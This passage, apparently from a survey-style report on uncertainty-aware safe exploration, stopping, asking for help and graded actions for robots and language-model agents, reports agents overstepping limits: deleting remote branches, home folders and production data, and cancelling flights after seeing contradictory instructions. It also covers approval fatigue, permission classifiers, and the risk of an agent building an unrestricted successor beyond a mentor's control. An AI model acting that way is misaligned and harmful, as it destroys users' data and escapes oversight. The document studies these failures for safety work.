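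Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Offline Robotic World Model*, tested how much λ matters. They trained a model of the four-legged robot ANYmal D on recorded movements and used the disagreement among five prediction networks as u. As the model predicted further ahead, this disagreement rose roughly in line with the model's actual errors. They then trained walking policies entirely inside the model. With λ at 0.5 or below, the policies earned high rewards in the model but failed badly on the real dynamics, where the robot collided with things or could not walk. With λ at 2 or above, the policies were too conservative. Values in between worked best. Li and colleagues also ran a policy trained this way on a physical robot.

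The useful range of λ was therefore narrow, and it was found by testing the finished policies outside the model. A designer who has only the recorded data, and chose offline learning because tests are dangerous, can't easily do the same.

### Corrections where the policy is unsure

An agent can also start with a policy learned from recorded data and improve it by experiment. In residual learning, the original policy stays fixed and a second, smaller policy learns to add a correction to each action. Early corrections are nearly random, so they can make a working policy fail.

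Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the correction only where the original policy is unsure:

action = original action, if u < τ
action = original action + correction, otherwise

The quantity u is either the distance to the nearest recorded state or the disagreement among several copies of the policy. The threshold τ shrinks during training, so the corrections spread from the least familiar states to all states. In one version of a task where a robot arm moves a can, τ falls to 37 per cent of its starting value after 400,000 steps and to 5 per cent after 1.2 million.

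This reverses the usual scaling rule, because the agent departs furthest from its normal behaviour where it is least certain. The argument is that the original policy can be improved most there. Across three simulated tasks with one type of original policy, the method beat every alternative tested. With another type, it did best on two tasks and roughly tied on the third. It also did better than Policy Decorator, which limits the size of every correction but mixes corrected and uncorrected actions without regard to uncertainty. When the robot worked from camera images, residual learning without the uncertainty rule fell to zero success early in training before it recovered. An ensemble version of the new method avoided this drop.

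The method assumes that a confident policy is a correct one. This assumption failed in two kitchen tasks, where the original policy had learned partly from aimless play and was often confident about useless movements. The distance signal brought no improvement over the original policy in these tasks, because states from aimless play also counted as familiar, but ensemble disagreement still helped. Dodeja and colleagues also tried a constant threshold. With it, the agent did not perform much better than the original policy, because it could not improve on familiar actions that it never varied.

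All the learning took place in simulation, where dropping a can does no damage, and the rewards measured only success. The results are good evidence that using uncertainty to guide exploration can shorten training, but they don't justify letting a physical robot explore where its uncertainty is highest.

### Pessimism about cost

A safety critic is a network that predicts the future cost of an action, such as the number of times a robot will enter a forbidden area. Training aims to increase the agent's reward while keeping this predicted cost below a limit. Ordinary critics often underestimate the cost of actions that are rare in the training data. A conservative critic therefore raises the predicted cost of actions missing from the data, just as conservative Q-learning lowers their predicted reward. If it raises costs everywhere, however, the predictions for safe and dangerous actions become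 too similar to help the agent choose between them.

Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026), in *Safe But Not Sorry*, presented at the AAMAS conference, concentrate the pessimism where the critic is uncertain. They multiply it by

log(1 + u) × (2 if the predicted cost is above average, otherwise 1)

where u measures how strongly a state and action could still change the critic. A cheap, familiar action with u = 0.1 gets a weight of about 0.1, and an expensive, unfamiliar one with u = 10 gets 4.8. The method also picks out the most uncertain cases and adjusts their predicted costs towards those of similar cases that the critic knows well.

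The table gives average reward and average cost for five simulated tasks. A good agent has a high reward and a cost below the limit.

| Task (cost limit) | No critic | Ordinary critic | Conservative critic | Uncertainty-weighted critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarGoal2 (5) | 8.74 / 5.36 | 7.54 / 5.65 | 8.65 / 5.28 | 8.84 / 5.05 |
| CarButton1 (5) | 6.20 / 9.50 | 5.12 / 5.96 | 5.48 / 5.57 | 6.38 / 6.01 |
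| CarButton2 (5) | 7.51 / 10.30 | 2.48 / 4.04 | 6.45 / 6.49 | 7.69 / 6.32 |
| FetchReach (5) | −4.36 / 8.19 | 1.98 / 3.18 | −1.53 / 3.91 | 3.92 / 3.20 |
| HalfCheetah (0.1) | 5.71 / 21.82 | 3.19 / 0.32 | 4.13 / 2.71 | 3.76 / 0.20 |

The paper's main claim, a reduction in safety violations of about 40 per cent, matches the CarButton1 result when the new critic is compared with an agent that had no safety critic. The conservative critic had a lower cost than the new critic on that task (5.57 against 6.01), though the difference is small compared with the variation between episodes. The new critic's clearer advantage is that it usually earned more reward at a similar cost. It still exceeded the cost limit in four of these five tasks, so it makes training less wasteful but does not enforce the constraint.

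Another measurement supports the explanation that uniform pessimism hides useful differences. On CarGoal2, Bethell and colleagues compared how predicted cost and true cost changed from place to place. The error was 1.95 for the conservative critic, 0.58 for the ordinary one and 0.10 for the new one.

### Conditions that change after training

Pessimism during training does not by itself detect a shift after deployment. MOPO uses its uncertainty estimate u only to calculate training rewards, and the finished policy turns each observation into an action without measuring whether the observation is familiar. Designers can keep the ensemble running and use its disagreement to scale actions, but they need to choose the scaling rule and a fallback separately. In residual learning, the threshold falls to zero by the end of training, so the robot applies its corrections in every state, however unfamiliar.

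SafeOpt keeps measuring, but its safe set can only grow, because the algorithm assumes that f never changes and so keeps every certificate it has issued. Suppose the robot has certified 1.35 metres per second on the wet floor and then reaches spilled detergent, where the friction coefficient is only 0.1. It now needs 93 centimetres to stop from that speed, but the block is 60 centimetres away. To explore safely again, it would have to discard its old certificates and start from a speed known to be safe on detergent, which it may not have.

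## Stopping, deferring and asking for help

A car waiting to turn across oncoming traffic can't make half a turn, so it turns if its confidence is above some threshold and otherwise uses its fallback.

The right threshold depends on how good or bad the fallback's outcome is. In the earlier database example, where success was worth 10 and failure −20, the agent needed a two-thirds chance of success because leaving the database alone was worth 0. If the old program stops working tonight, so that leaving the database alone is worth −5, a chance of one half is enough. To set the threshold, designers have to estimate how well the fallback will work in unfamiliar conditions, where estimates are least reliable.

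### What makes a fallback safe

Self-driving cars have a standard fallback, the "minimal risk condition". A car that can no longer drive safely slows down, pulls over if it can, stops and turns on its hazard lights. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) points out that this fallback assumes that less motion means less risk and that other road users can adapt to a stationary car. The paper collects public reports of cases where these assumptions failed. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time in the traffic lanes of a San Francisco neighbourhood and blocked its narrow streets. In 2024, several cars in Austin pulled over in severe weather, as their designers intended, but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp. These reports show that stopping can do harm, but not how often it does.

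A stop can also become less safe with time. *Automated vehicles* (2026) gives the example of a car on the hard shoulder, where the risk of staying may be slightly above the accepted level. The car, or someone responsible for it, then has to decide what to do next, and designs often don't provide for this. Suppose other traffic has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of hitting the stopped car, while driving slowly to the next exit would take two minutes at a risk of 5 in 10,000 per minute. Staying put is then safer only if help arrives in less than ten minutes.

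A safe fallback has to be something the agent can do, and it has to remain safe until help arrives. It also shouldn't rely on the predictions that have just become unreliable. A robot that brakes on detergent still slides, so even stopping depends on an assumption about grip. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) similarly argues that a manoeuvre chosen without checking a car's surroundings may happen to end safely, but shouldn't be called a minimal risk manoeuvre.

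Somebody also has to know in advance which action is safe. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) explains why with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two untried actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low reward forever, and nothing in its experience distinguishes them. More computing power can't help, because the agent lacks information. Designers can supply that information, as they do when they program a car to pull over. Otherwise, the agent has to infer it from related experience or get it from a mentor, meaning a trusted person or policy that makes the decision for it.

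### Learning which action is cautious

In *Learning to Be Cautious* (2021), Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues tested whether an agent can work out for itself which action is cautious. They trained an ensemble of 2,000 neural networks to predict rewards in familiar situations, then treated each network's prediction in a new situation as a separate guess about what the agent would earn there.

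The agent then repeatedly draws N of these guesses, finds the k under which its current policy does worst, and improves the policy against those. It plans for something close to the worst case when k = 1 and N = 20, and for the average when k = N. The method is closely related to conditional value at risk, with k/N as the share of worst cases.

In the first task, the agent labelled handwritten digits. It received a reward of 1 for a correct label, 0 for a wrong one and 0.25 for asking for help. The researchers then gave it pictures of clothing and letters. Suppose five networks predict rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6, 0.1 and 0 for labelling a boot "1", and all five predict 0.25 for asking for help. An agent that chooses the action with the highest average prediction labels the boot "1", because the average for that label is 0.48, but an agent that compares the lowest predictions asks for help,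 because 0.25 is higher than 0.

When the most cautious agent planned for each picture separately, it asked for help on 89 per cent of the clothing and 68 per cent of the letters, but only 2 per cent of new digits. An agent relying on a single network asked for help on about 2 per cent of the clothing and 1 per cent of the letters. The letters the cautious agent mistook for digits were ones like "o" and "s", which look like 0 and 5.

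When the same agent had to find one policy for all the pictures at once, it asked for help on only 29 per cent of the clothing and 6 per cent of the letters. Here it chose the worst guess by its average over every picture, and a guess that is bad for one boot may be fairly good on average.

The next task had no help option, and the cautious choice was less obvious. Choosing label *a* earned *a* + 1 if correct and lost (*a* + 2)/9 if wrong. Labelling a picture "0" gained 1 or lost 0.22, while labelling it "9" gained 10 or lost 1.22. For a random digit, every label has the same expected reward, −0.1, but low labels risk less. Nobody told the agent this, yet on pictures of clothing the cautious policies systematically chose lower labels. The difference was smaller on letters. In another version, help was available only when the input included a certain signal, and asking without it was the worst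 possible action. The cautious policies often asked when the signal was present, but when it was absent they never asked and chose low labels instead.

The last task was a small driving simulation in which obstacles appeared only in the ditches beside the road during training. The agent earned 1 point for each space it moved forward and lost points equal to twice its speed for hitting an obstacle. When obstacles then appeared on the road, the policies that planned for the average almost always drove at full speed. The more cautious policies drove more slowly and hit fewer obstacles, because some of the networks predicted that a collision on the road would be as bad as one in a ditch.

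These results are good evidence that designers don't always have to label the cautious action, but the agent needs enough relevant experience to find it. When the researchers added noise to the rewards and trained the networks on only 1 per cent of the digits, planning for bad guesses no longer made the agent ask for help, because the networks had not learned that asking reliably brings a reward.

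Even with enough data, the networks' agreement about help has a weak basis. Asking earned the same amount for every digit, so training tends to produce networks that predict this amount for any picture. They would probably still agree that asking earns 0.25 if nobody were available to answer questions about clothing. The method also assumes that the agent knows exactly how the world responds to its actions and is unsure only about rewards, so it would not cover the wet corridor.

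### Learning to return to familiar states

An agent can also respond to an unfamiliar state by trying to return to a familiar one. *SeRO* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a four-legged robot that has never been on its back. If someone knocks it over, its walking policy is useless, and stopping leaves it stuck. When trained simulated robots started in positions unlike any in their training, the average score of the four-legged "Ant" fell from 5,555 to about 1, and that of a running robot fell from 11,896 to −635.

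SeRO retrains the robot on the spot. It uses dropout to measure how unfamiliar the robot's state is, scales the result to a distance d between 0 and 1, and gives the robot a reward of −d until it is back in a familiar state. The robot learns to turn over without a reward designed for that task. A second term keeps its actions close to those of the original policy where d is small, so that it can still walk. Kim and colleagues report that SeRO restored performance better than ordinary retraining, with less data.

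The robot learns to recover by trial and error, which is acceptable in a simulator but not when a real robot is sliding towards a staircase. The reward also works only if the signal it is based on is reliable. Some of the dropout readings described earlier were higher in familiar states than in unfamiliar ones, and a reward based on them would teach the robot to move further away from familiar states.

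### Planning for the worst plausible world

A mentor may be able to identify a safe action when neither the designers nor the agent can. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealised agent that uses a mentor to avoid disasters nobody has thought to specify.

The agent has many models of how the world might work and updates its degree of belief in each as evidence comes in. Starting with the most credible, it adds models until they account for more than a share β of its belief, then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward among them. Suppose it has three models, with beliefs of 60, 36 and 4 per cent, and β is 0.95, so it considers the first two. Route A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second, while route B earns 0.6 and 0.5. The agent takes route B because its worst case is better. If β is 0.99, the agent also has to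 consider the third model, in which both routes earn nothing. The worst case is then zero whatever the agent does, so it defers to the mentor.

The agent also defers to its mentor at random, more often when the mentor's way of acting might earn much more than the agent's own plan. Without these random deferrals, its pessimism would keep it from ever learning the mentor's better strategies. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its chance of deferring falls to zero, but they don't prove how quickly.

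Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before. For each model of the world, the agent also has an altered copy that makes the same predictions until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the true model from its altered copy, so the ratio c of the agent's belief in the copy to its belief in the true model never changes. If β is high enough, the copy is always among the models the agent considers. Any action that causes E then has a worst-case value of zero, so the agent chooses something else or defers. The result is

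P(the agent never causes E first) ≥ 1 − (1 − β)/(cw)

where w is the agent's initial belief in the true model. Designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. But the theorem assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, that its real rewards always stay above some positive minimum, and that a program could recognise E within set limits on time and memory. The mentor can still cause E, so the theorem prevents a disaster only if the mentor would never cause it.

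The agent may need to be extremely pessimistic. If w is 1 per cent and c is one in a thousand, β must be 0.9999999 to keep the risk of a given event below 1 per cent. Cohen and Hutter reply that the agent could first watch the mentor act for a long time, which would raise its belief in the true model.

They also show that the agent does more than copy its mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to pick heads or tails, and heads earns 1 while tails earns one half, the agent learns to pick heads more than half the time. The agent in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) only imitates. It deliberately underestimates the probability that a demonstrator would take each action, and asks for help with the probability left over. If its estimates are 50 per cent for braking and 30 per cent for steering, it asks 20 per cent of the time. According to *RL, but don't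 do anything I wouldn't do* (2024), the cubes of the agent's probabilities of asking sum to a finite total over all time, so long stretches of frequent asking must eventually end.

### The Golden Handcuffs agent

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes a simpler design with a similar effect. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers a reward of −L possible, where L is large. After a long run of good rewards, the agent therefore sees little to gain from a new scheme and much to lose.

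The agent plans for the average over its models rather than the worst case. If it gives probability p to receiving −L forever, the value it predicts can be at most

1 − (L + 1)p

A mentor is in control whenever the predicted value is −1 or lower. With L = 999, a 0.2 per cent chance of permanent loss is enough for the mentor to take over.

Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. If the agent is acting on its own at step t, it hands control to a mentor with probability t^(−1/3). The mentor then acts for a set period, and these periods slowly lengthen as t grows. The share of time under a mentor eventually shrinks to zero, but this can take very long. For an agent that looks about 100 steps ahead (a discount factor of 0.99), the formulas imply that mentors would still be acting about 70 per cent of the time after a million steps, and about a quarter of the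 time after a billion.

The performance guarantee compares the agent's expected reward at each step with what the best mentor would earn from the same point. Ebtekar and Cohen bound the sum of the squared shortfalls. After T steps, it is at most of order T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, so the bound on the average squared shortfall falls to about a tenth each time the agent runs a thousand times longer. But the bound also grows with the square of L. With L = 999, one of its terms is 6 million times T^(2/3). Since no shortfall can exceed 1, the bound is uninformative until about 2 × 10²⁰ steps have passed. The agent may do far better, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

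The safety result is that if L is large enough, the agent never causes a simple event before a mentor does. An event is simple if a short program can recognise it, and each extra bit of program doubles the required L. An event that takes 100 bits to describe, about a dozen characters of text, needs an L of around 10³⁰ times an unspecified constant. Increasing L covers more events but weakens the performance guarantee. The protection also weakens as mentors cause an event more often, and eventually the agent may cause it too.

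### How many questions an agent has to ask

Ebtekar and Cohen compare the agent with the mentor from the agent's current state. By that measure, an agent that has crashed a car does well if the mentor could do no better after the crash, so their performance guarantee doesn't rule out disaster without the separate safety result. Plaut and colleagues use a stricter comparison, in which the agent and the mentor start in the same state and each continues from the results of its own actions. A crash therefore counts against the agent for the rest of the run.

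*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) proves that asking for help isn't always enough to prevent a catastrophe. If the right action can change unpredictably from one kind of situation to the next, an agent can't use an answer about one kind to decide what to do in another. In the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor it asks never would.

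The positive results also assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn, and that advice carries over between similar situations. For example, if the mentor would brake in one situation, braking in a slightly different one can be only slightly more dangerous than the mentor's own choice there. The algorithm learns to predict what the mentor would do. It acts on a prediction only if the mentor has recommended that action in a similar enough situation, and otherwise asks the mentor. It also asks at random now and then to correct its predictions.

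In the 2024 paper, the extra chance of catastrophe compared with the mentor, added up over the whole run, falls towards zero as the planned run gets longer. In the 2025 paper, both the total reward lost relative to the mentor and the number of questions grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

where n is the number of variables that describe a situation. Both therefore become a vanishing share of T, but very slowly if n is large. The table applies the formula to a million steps, leaving out constants and logarithms.

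| Variables describing a situation | Questions in a million steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | 32,000 |
| 2 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 534,000 |
| 100 | 934,000 |

An agent that works from camera images could have thousands of variables, and would ask for help almost all the time. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge the problem and suggest giving the agent recorded examples first, so that it doesn't have to learn everything by asking.

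### From ideal agents to real ones

No computer can run the Golden Handcuffs agent, because it considers every environment a program could generate. Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple sets of models. Ebtekar and Cohen reply that neural networks may succeed because they approximate this kind of reasoning. If so, it might be possible to adapt existing training methods. They add that experiments are needed to learn whether designers can find a workable balance between safety and performance.

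Both safety theorems depend on the agent having, for every event they cover, a model in which that event ends in disaster. An approximation could easily fail to meet this condition, because training an ensemble of five networks on the same data doesn't ensure that it will include such a model. In the driving simulation, some networks did predict that hitting obstacles on the road would be bad, but only because the agent had hit them in ditches.

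### A mentor who is also out of depth

All these guarantees depend on the mentor's competence. If a hospital robot calls a porter who has never seen the spilled chemical either, it repeats the porter's mistakes. Plaut, Zhu and Russell say that dangerous applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such mentor exists, it may be better to avoid the application. Ebtekar and Cohen note that a mentor needs to know only one safe action and doesn't have to recognise every dangerous one. This is an advantage over systems in which a person has to spot and block bad actions, for example by approving or refusing a software agent's commands.

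But a safe action may be hard to find in a situation that somebody else created. For example, a driver who would never drive onto an icy bridge might be given control of a car halfway across one. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that more research is needed on whether mentors can stay safe when they inherit the results of other policies' actions. They also warn that the agent might build a successor without the same restrictions, and that a mentor who took control of the original agent might be unable to stop the successor.

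The mentors in the formal models also answer instantly. A remote operator, however, takes 20 seconds to understand the scene, and in that time a car travelling at 13 metres per second covers 260 metres.

### Novelty depends on the description

Any moment is new under some description, because its exact date and time have never occurred before. The Golden Handcuffs agent therefore counts a moment as more novel when a shorter program can pick it out. But a very short program can pick out step 1,048,576 (2²⁰), so with a large enough L the agent hands over at that step even if nothing unusual is happening. Conversely, a harmful drug interaction that only a specialist would recognise may take a long program to describe, in which case the guarantee won't cover it unless L is enormous.

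The agent also can't tell good novelty from bad. Ebtekar and Cohen concede that this could stop it from achieving anything its mentors can't. They suggest using more capable or adventurous mentors, if somebody can formally verify that they are safe.

Plaut and colleagues define novelty as distance from earlier questions, so it depends on how the agent represents a situation. In their example, spots of 3 and 3.1 millimetres on an X-ray usually carry about the same risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 millimetres, an agent that compared only sizes would wrongly apply advice about one spot to the other. They argue that a better representation would place the two spots far apart, and that the agent doesn't need to know this representation as long as it can measure how far a new case is from earlier ones.

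That still assumes a perfect detector of unfamiliar situations, which they acknowledge nobody has. When dim light makes a wet floor look dry to the delivery robot, the measured distance from familiar situations is zero, so the robot drives on without asking for help.

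## Language-model agents

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, such as a command line, an email account or a payment service. Unlike a trader or a robot, it has no single number it can reduce to make its actions smaller, so its designers first have to decide what makes one call larger than another.

### What makes a software action large

As in the earlier disk-space example, the size of an action depends on the command's scope, which the agent's permissions limit, and on whether anybody can undo it. It also depends on the money or data at stake. An action can be large by one of these measures and small by another. Deleting the only copy of one file is permanent but may do little harm. Changing a setting on 500 servers is easy to reverse, but all 500 may be down until somebody reverses it.

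Designers usually sort actions into a few classes. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides the tools in its test environments into those that look something up, check something or change something. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes an agent system whose developers mark each kind of action as always, never or maybe irreversible. Uploading a file always needs the user's approval, and scrolling never does. Clicking a button is a "maybe" because it could open a menu or place an order, so a second language model judges each click.

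Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how its coding agent's actions are sorted into three tiers in this mode. The agent can read and search freely. It can also edit files inside the project, because people can review those edits through version control. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to a classifier that can block them.

The agent can still misjudge the size of its action. In one example adapted from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches (parallel versions of the code), and it issued a command to delete the remote ones, although the user may have meant only local copies. In another, a user said "cancel my job" and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to somebody else.

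### One task in graded steps

Suppose a billing error overcharged 4,000 customers by $12 each, and an agent has to refund them. The agent can move to the live system gradually.

| Step | What the agent can change | Money at stake | What the step might reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the billing records | Nothing | $0 | Who was overcharged |
| Draft the refund script | Its own files | $0 | Whether a reviewer agrees with the plan |
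| Run the script on a copy of the database | The copy | $0 | 300 customers would be paid twice |
| Refund ten customers | Ten live accounts | $120 | Whether the payment service works as expected |
| Refund the rest | 3,990 live accounts | $47,880 | |

The scaling rule determines how far down the table this agent may go without asking. The ten live refunds are worth doing because the copy may differ from the real system. Permissions can follow the same steps, starting with read-only access and allowing payments only in the last two. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends access that is narrow, temporary and revocable.

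The form of a command also affects how much damage an unnoticed change can do. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, tested 640 code edits on 224 files. When the files' contents had moved by one line, edits that identified their target by line number corrupted 99.1 per cent of files, while edits that quoted the text to be replaced failed without corrupting them.

### Three uncertainty signals

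Language models write text in short pieces called tokens and calculate a probability for each. Suppose an agent writes a delete command in four tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, where the last is the folder name. Perplexity, a common summary, is one divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities, or 1.9. It would be the same if all four tokens had a probability of 0.52, so it doesn't show which token is uncertain. The lowest probability would identify the folder name, but a token can also have a low probability because several wordings were equally good.

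A second signal is how much the agent's answers disagree when it does the same task several times. Measuring this multiplies the compute needed and requires finished answers, so it can't give a warning halfway through a task. It is also awkward for actions with consequences, since an agent can't send a payment repeatedly to check whether its choices are consistent.

The third is stated confidence, for which designers simply ask the model for a number from 0 to 100.

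### How well the signals predict failure

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Last Step Matters*, tested all three on long research tasks, mostly searches for hard-to-find facts. They used five models and three sets of questions, and measured AUROC, here the probability that a failed run has a higher uncertainty reading than a successful one. Stated confidence did best overall, averaging 0.85 at the end of a run. But halfway through, neither it nor any token-based signal exceeded 0.60, and 90 per cent of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

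The likely reason is that agents keep changing direction, an average of 8.5 times per run on one set of questions. Low confidence in a search that the agent later abandons has little bearing on the final answer.

The agents were also overconfident. Halfway through their runs, their average stated confidence was 77 per cent, but only 31 per cent of runs succeeded. An agent that scaled its actions in proportion to its stated confidence would act at about three-quarters of full size while failing more than two-thirds of the time. A threshold would do little better. Stopping every run in which confidence was below 90 per cent at the halfway point would catch 96 per cent of the failures, but 36 per cent of the stopped runs would have succeeded, almost the same share as among all runs.

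Stated confidence was more useful on command-line tasks, where three models had scores between 0.66 and 0.78 at the halfway point. Li and colleagues suggest that commands leave lasting changes, so early steps constrain later ones and agents change direction less often.

In tests on research tasks, restarting after a finished run with low confidence worked better than pausing to reflect midway. Restarting is harmless when the agent has only read web pages, but it can't undo a refund the agent has issued. This is a reason to leave irreversible steps until last, when the agent's stated confidence is most informative.

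Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that confidence in single steps can't simply be combined into confidence in a whole task. Suppose a task has ten steps and the agent is right 90 per cent of the time at each one, as it claims. If the errors are independent, it completes 35 per cent of runs without an error. If the errors all fall in the same tenth of runs, the figure is 90 per cent, and if every run contains exactly one error, it is zero. In their experiments with four models and up to 50 steps, stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number.

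Coding agents are overconfident too. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), three models succeeded on 22 to 35 per cent of tasks, and all of them overestimated their chances of success both before and after the work. An agent's behaviour may be a more promising sign of failure. *From Sequence to Structure* (2026) found that at the step where a failing run looked most abnormal, the agent was usually repeating itself and making no progress.

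Predicting failure more accurately may not improve an agent's decisions. *From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) tested several kinds of correction at every step of agents' runs and continued each run to the end. Signals that better predicted failure did not produce larger improvements, because some likely failures cannot be fixed. An agent therefore needs to determine whether slowing down or asking would change the result.

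### Carrying on after seeing the problem

Liu and colleagues come closer to testing what happens when familiar conditions change, which comparing research with coding doesn't do. Each of their 263 pairs of tasks has one workable task and one that differs in a single detail that should make the agent stop, such as a missing instruction, a broken tool or two records that contradict each other. An agent gets credit for a pair only if it acts on the workable task and refuses or asks a question on the other.

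Across 17 models, agents acted correctly on 80.6 per cent of the workable tasks but held back correctly on only 59.1 per cent of the others. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of pairs right. Contradictory evidence was the hardest problem, with 28 per cent of pairs correct on average, and missing tools were the easiest, with 67 per cent. Stronger models have since succeeded the newest ones tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

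When a problem emerged only during the task, 74 per cent of the failures came after the agent had received tool output that revealed it. Some agents cancelled a flight and only then noticed that the rebooking instructions were contradictory. A more sensitive detector would not have helped in these cases, because the agent had the information and went ahead.

The agents were also no more careful with larger actions. They correctly held back on 58.5 per cent of tasks that would change something, compared with 61.8 per cent of tasks that only required a report.

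### Trading agents that ignored volatility

DX Research Group, a laboratory that runs trading platforms for language-model agents, studied the trading agents described earlier, which did not reduce their leverage in volatile markets. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* covers two of the laboratory's platforms. The results on position size come from the second, where agents trade perpetual futures, contracts that let a trader bet on a price with borrowed money. The agents opened and closed 6,400 positions between June and late July 2026. The researchers sorted these positions into six equal groups by how much the asset's price had varied over the previous 24 hours.

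| Group | Hourly volatility | Median leverage | Median position | Liquidated | Median return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (calmest) | 0.31% | 5.0 | $3,500 | 0.7% | −0.11% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 5.0 | $4,000 | 2.2% | −0.34% |
| 3 | 0.70% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.6% | −0.45% |
| 4 | 0.94% | 5.0 | $5,140 | 3.9% | −0.49% |
| 5 | 1.22% | 5.0 | $5,405 | 3.6% | −0.55% |
| 6 (most volatile) | 1.75% | 5.0 | $5,000 | 4.3% | −0.98% |

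At a leverage of 5, a 20 per cent price move against the trader wipes out the deposit, and the exchange liquidates (forcibly closes) the position shortly before that point. Volatility was 5.7 times as high in the most volatile group as in the calmest, so volatility targeting would have cut a leverage of 5 in the calmest group to about 0.9 in the most volatile. Position sizes in dollars even tended to rise with volatility.

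Most of the increase in liquidations came between the first and third groups. Liquidated positions made up 3.2 per cent of all positions but accounted for 74 per cent of gross losses.

The platform's settings explained leverage much better than the market did. Each user chose a risk level from 1 to 5, and every extra level added about 0.4 to leverage. Agents configured to follow price trends and trade as often as possible held about 11 per cent of the positions but accounted for 62 per cent of the liquidations.

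The group tried to make agents more careful by requiring them to calculate how far the price could move before liquidation. The agents did so in 45 per cent of entries but still chose the same sizes. Agents that stated the distance were liquidated in 5.8 per cent of cases, compared with 1.2 per cent for the others. The group attributes this to stating the distance being a sign of aggressive trading. Because agents were not randomly assigned to state the distance, we cannot conclude from these figures that the calculation itself did harm, but there is no sign that it helped.

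Most accounts were simulated, with live prices but no real money. The simulation left out some trading costs and liquidated positions about twice as late as the real exchange would, so the true danger was probably greater. Nearly all active agents used one model, qwen3.7-plus. The researchers also built the platform, and outsiders cannot access the raw data.

### Instructions, training and enforced limits

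The group concludes that designers should control position size in the tool that places the order, for example by scaling leverage to volatility, rather than rely on the model to do it. It did not test the volatility rule. Its best evidence is a calculation that a different rule, automatically closing each position after a 2 per cent loss or a 4 per cent gain, would have improved the average result by 0.39 percentage points per position, mainly by preventing the largest losses. The trades would still have lost money overall.

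In the same data, when users named a leverage in their written strategy, agents followed it closely, with a rank correlation of 0.84. This is evidence against distrusting instructions in general, although the agents did not work out a suitable leverage from the risk.

Training can also make agents more careful. OpenAI found that its coding models tended to destroy data when a user edited files while they were working. According to its *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-5.2-Codex alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits alone. Scores for avoiding destructive actions rose from 0.66 to 0.76 over four models, but only from 0.75 to 0.76 between the last two, so the effect of this particular training is unclear.

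OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes replacing extra cautionary prompts with training. The avoidance score fell from 0.88 for GPT-5.5 to 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and each model finished the task correctly without overwriting anything in only 44 per cent of cases. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra took significantly fewer potentially destructive actions than GPT-5.6 Sol, and was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks.

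These gains make mistakes rarer, and an enforced limit reduces the damage from those that remain. In July 2026, *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol Accused of Deleting Files, Production Data* (Ticong, 2026) described three developers' complaints of lost files and live data. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent Codex, explained that the model could mistakenly delete the user's whole home folder while setting up a temporary folder (quoted in Willison, 2026). This happened most often when users had given the model full access and switched off the sandbox, which by default confines edits to the current project (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, OpenAI, 2026).

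Enforced limits can also fail. In one 48-hour period on the DX platform, a technical error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders. The group's remedy is to combine each position and its protective order into a single order, so that neither can exist without the other.

### Approval and needless interruption

A person who approves each risky step acts as a mentor, but may stop paying attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, the researchers replaced the command in one permission request with a clearly dangerous one. 13.6 per cent of testers refused it, while the auto mode classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 requests.

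The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful, and Anthropic was comparing people with its own product. Even so, Anthropic's usage data suggest that ordinary users rarely refuse permission requests. They approve 97 per cent of them, but reject 39 per cent of the plans that the agent submits for approval. Users may therefore consider a few questions about whole plans more carefully than hundreds about single commands. According to the survey of vulnerabilities, a request should also describe the actual effect, such as which email goes to whom with which attachment, rather than just ask whether to continue.

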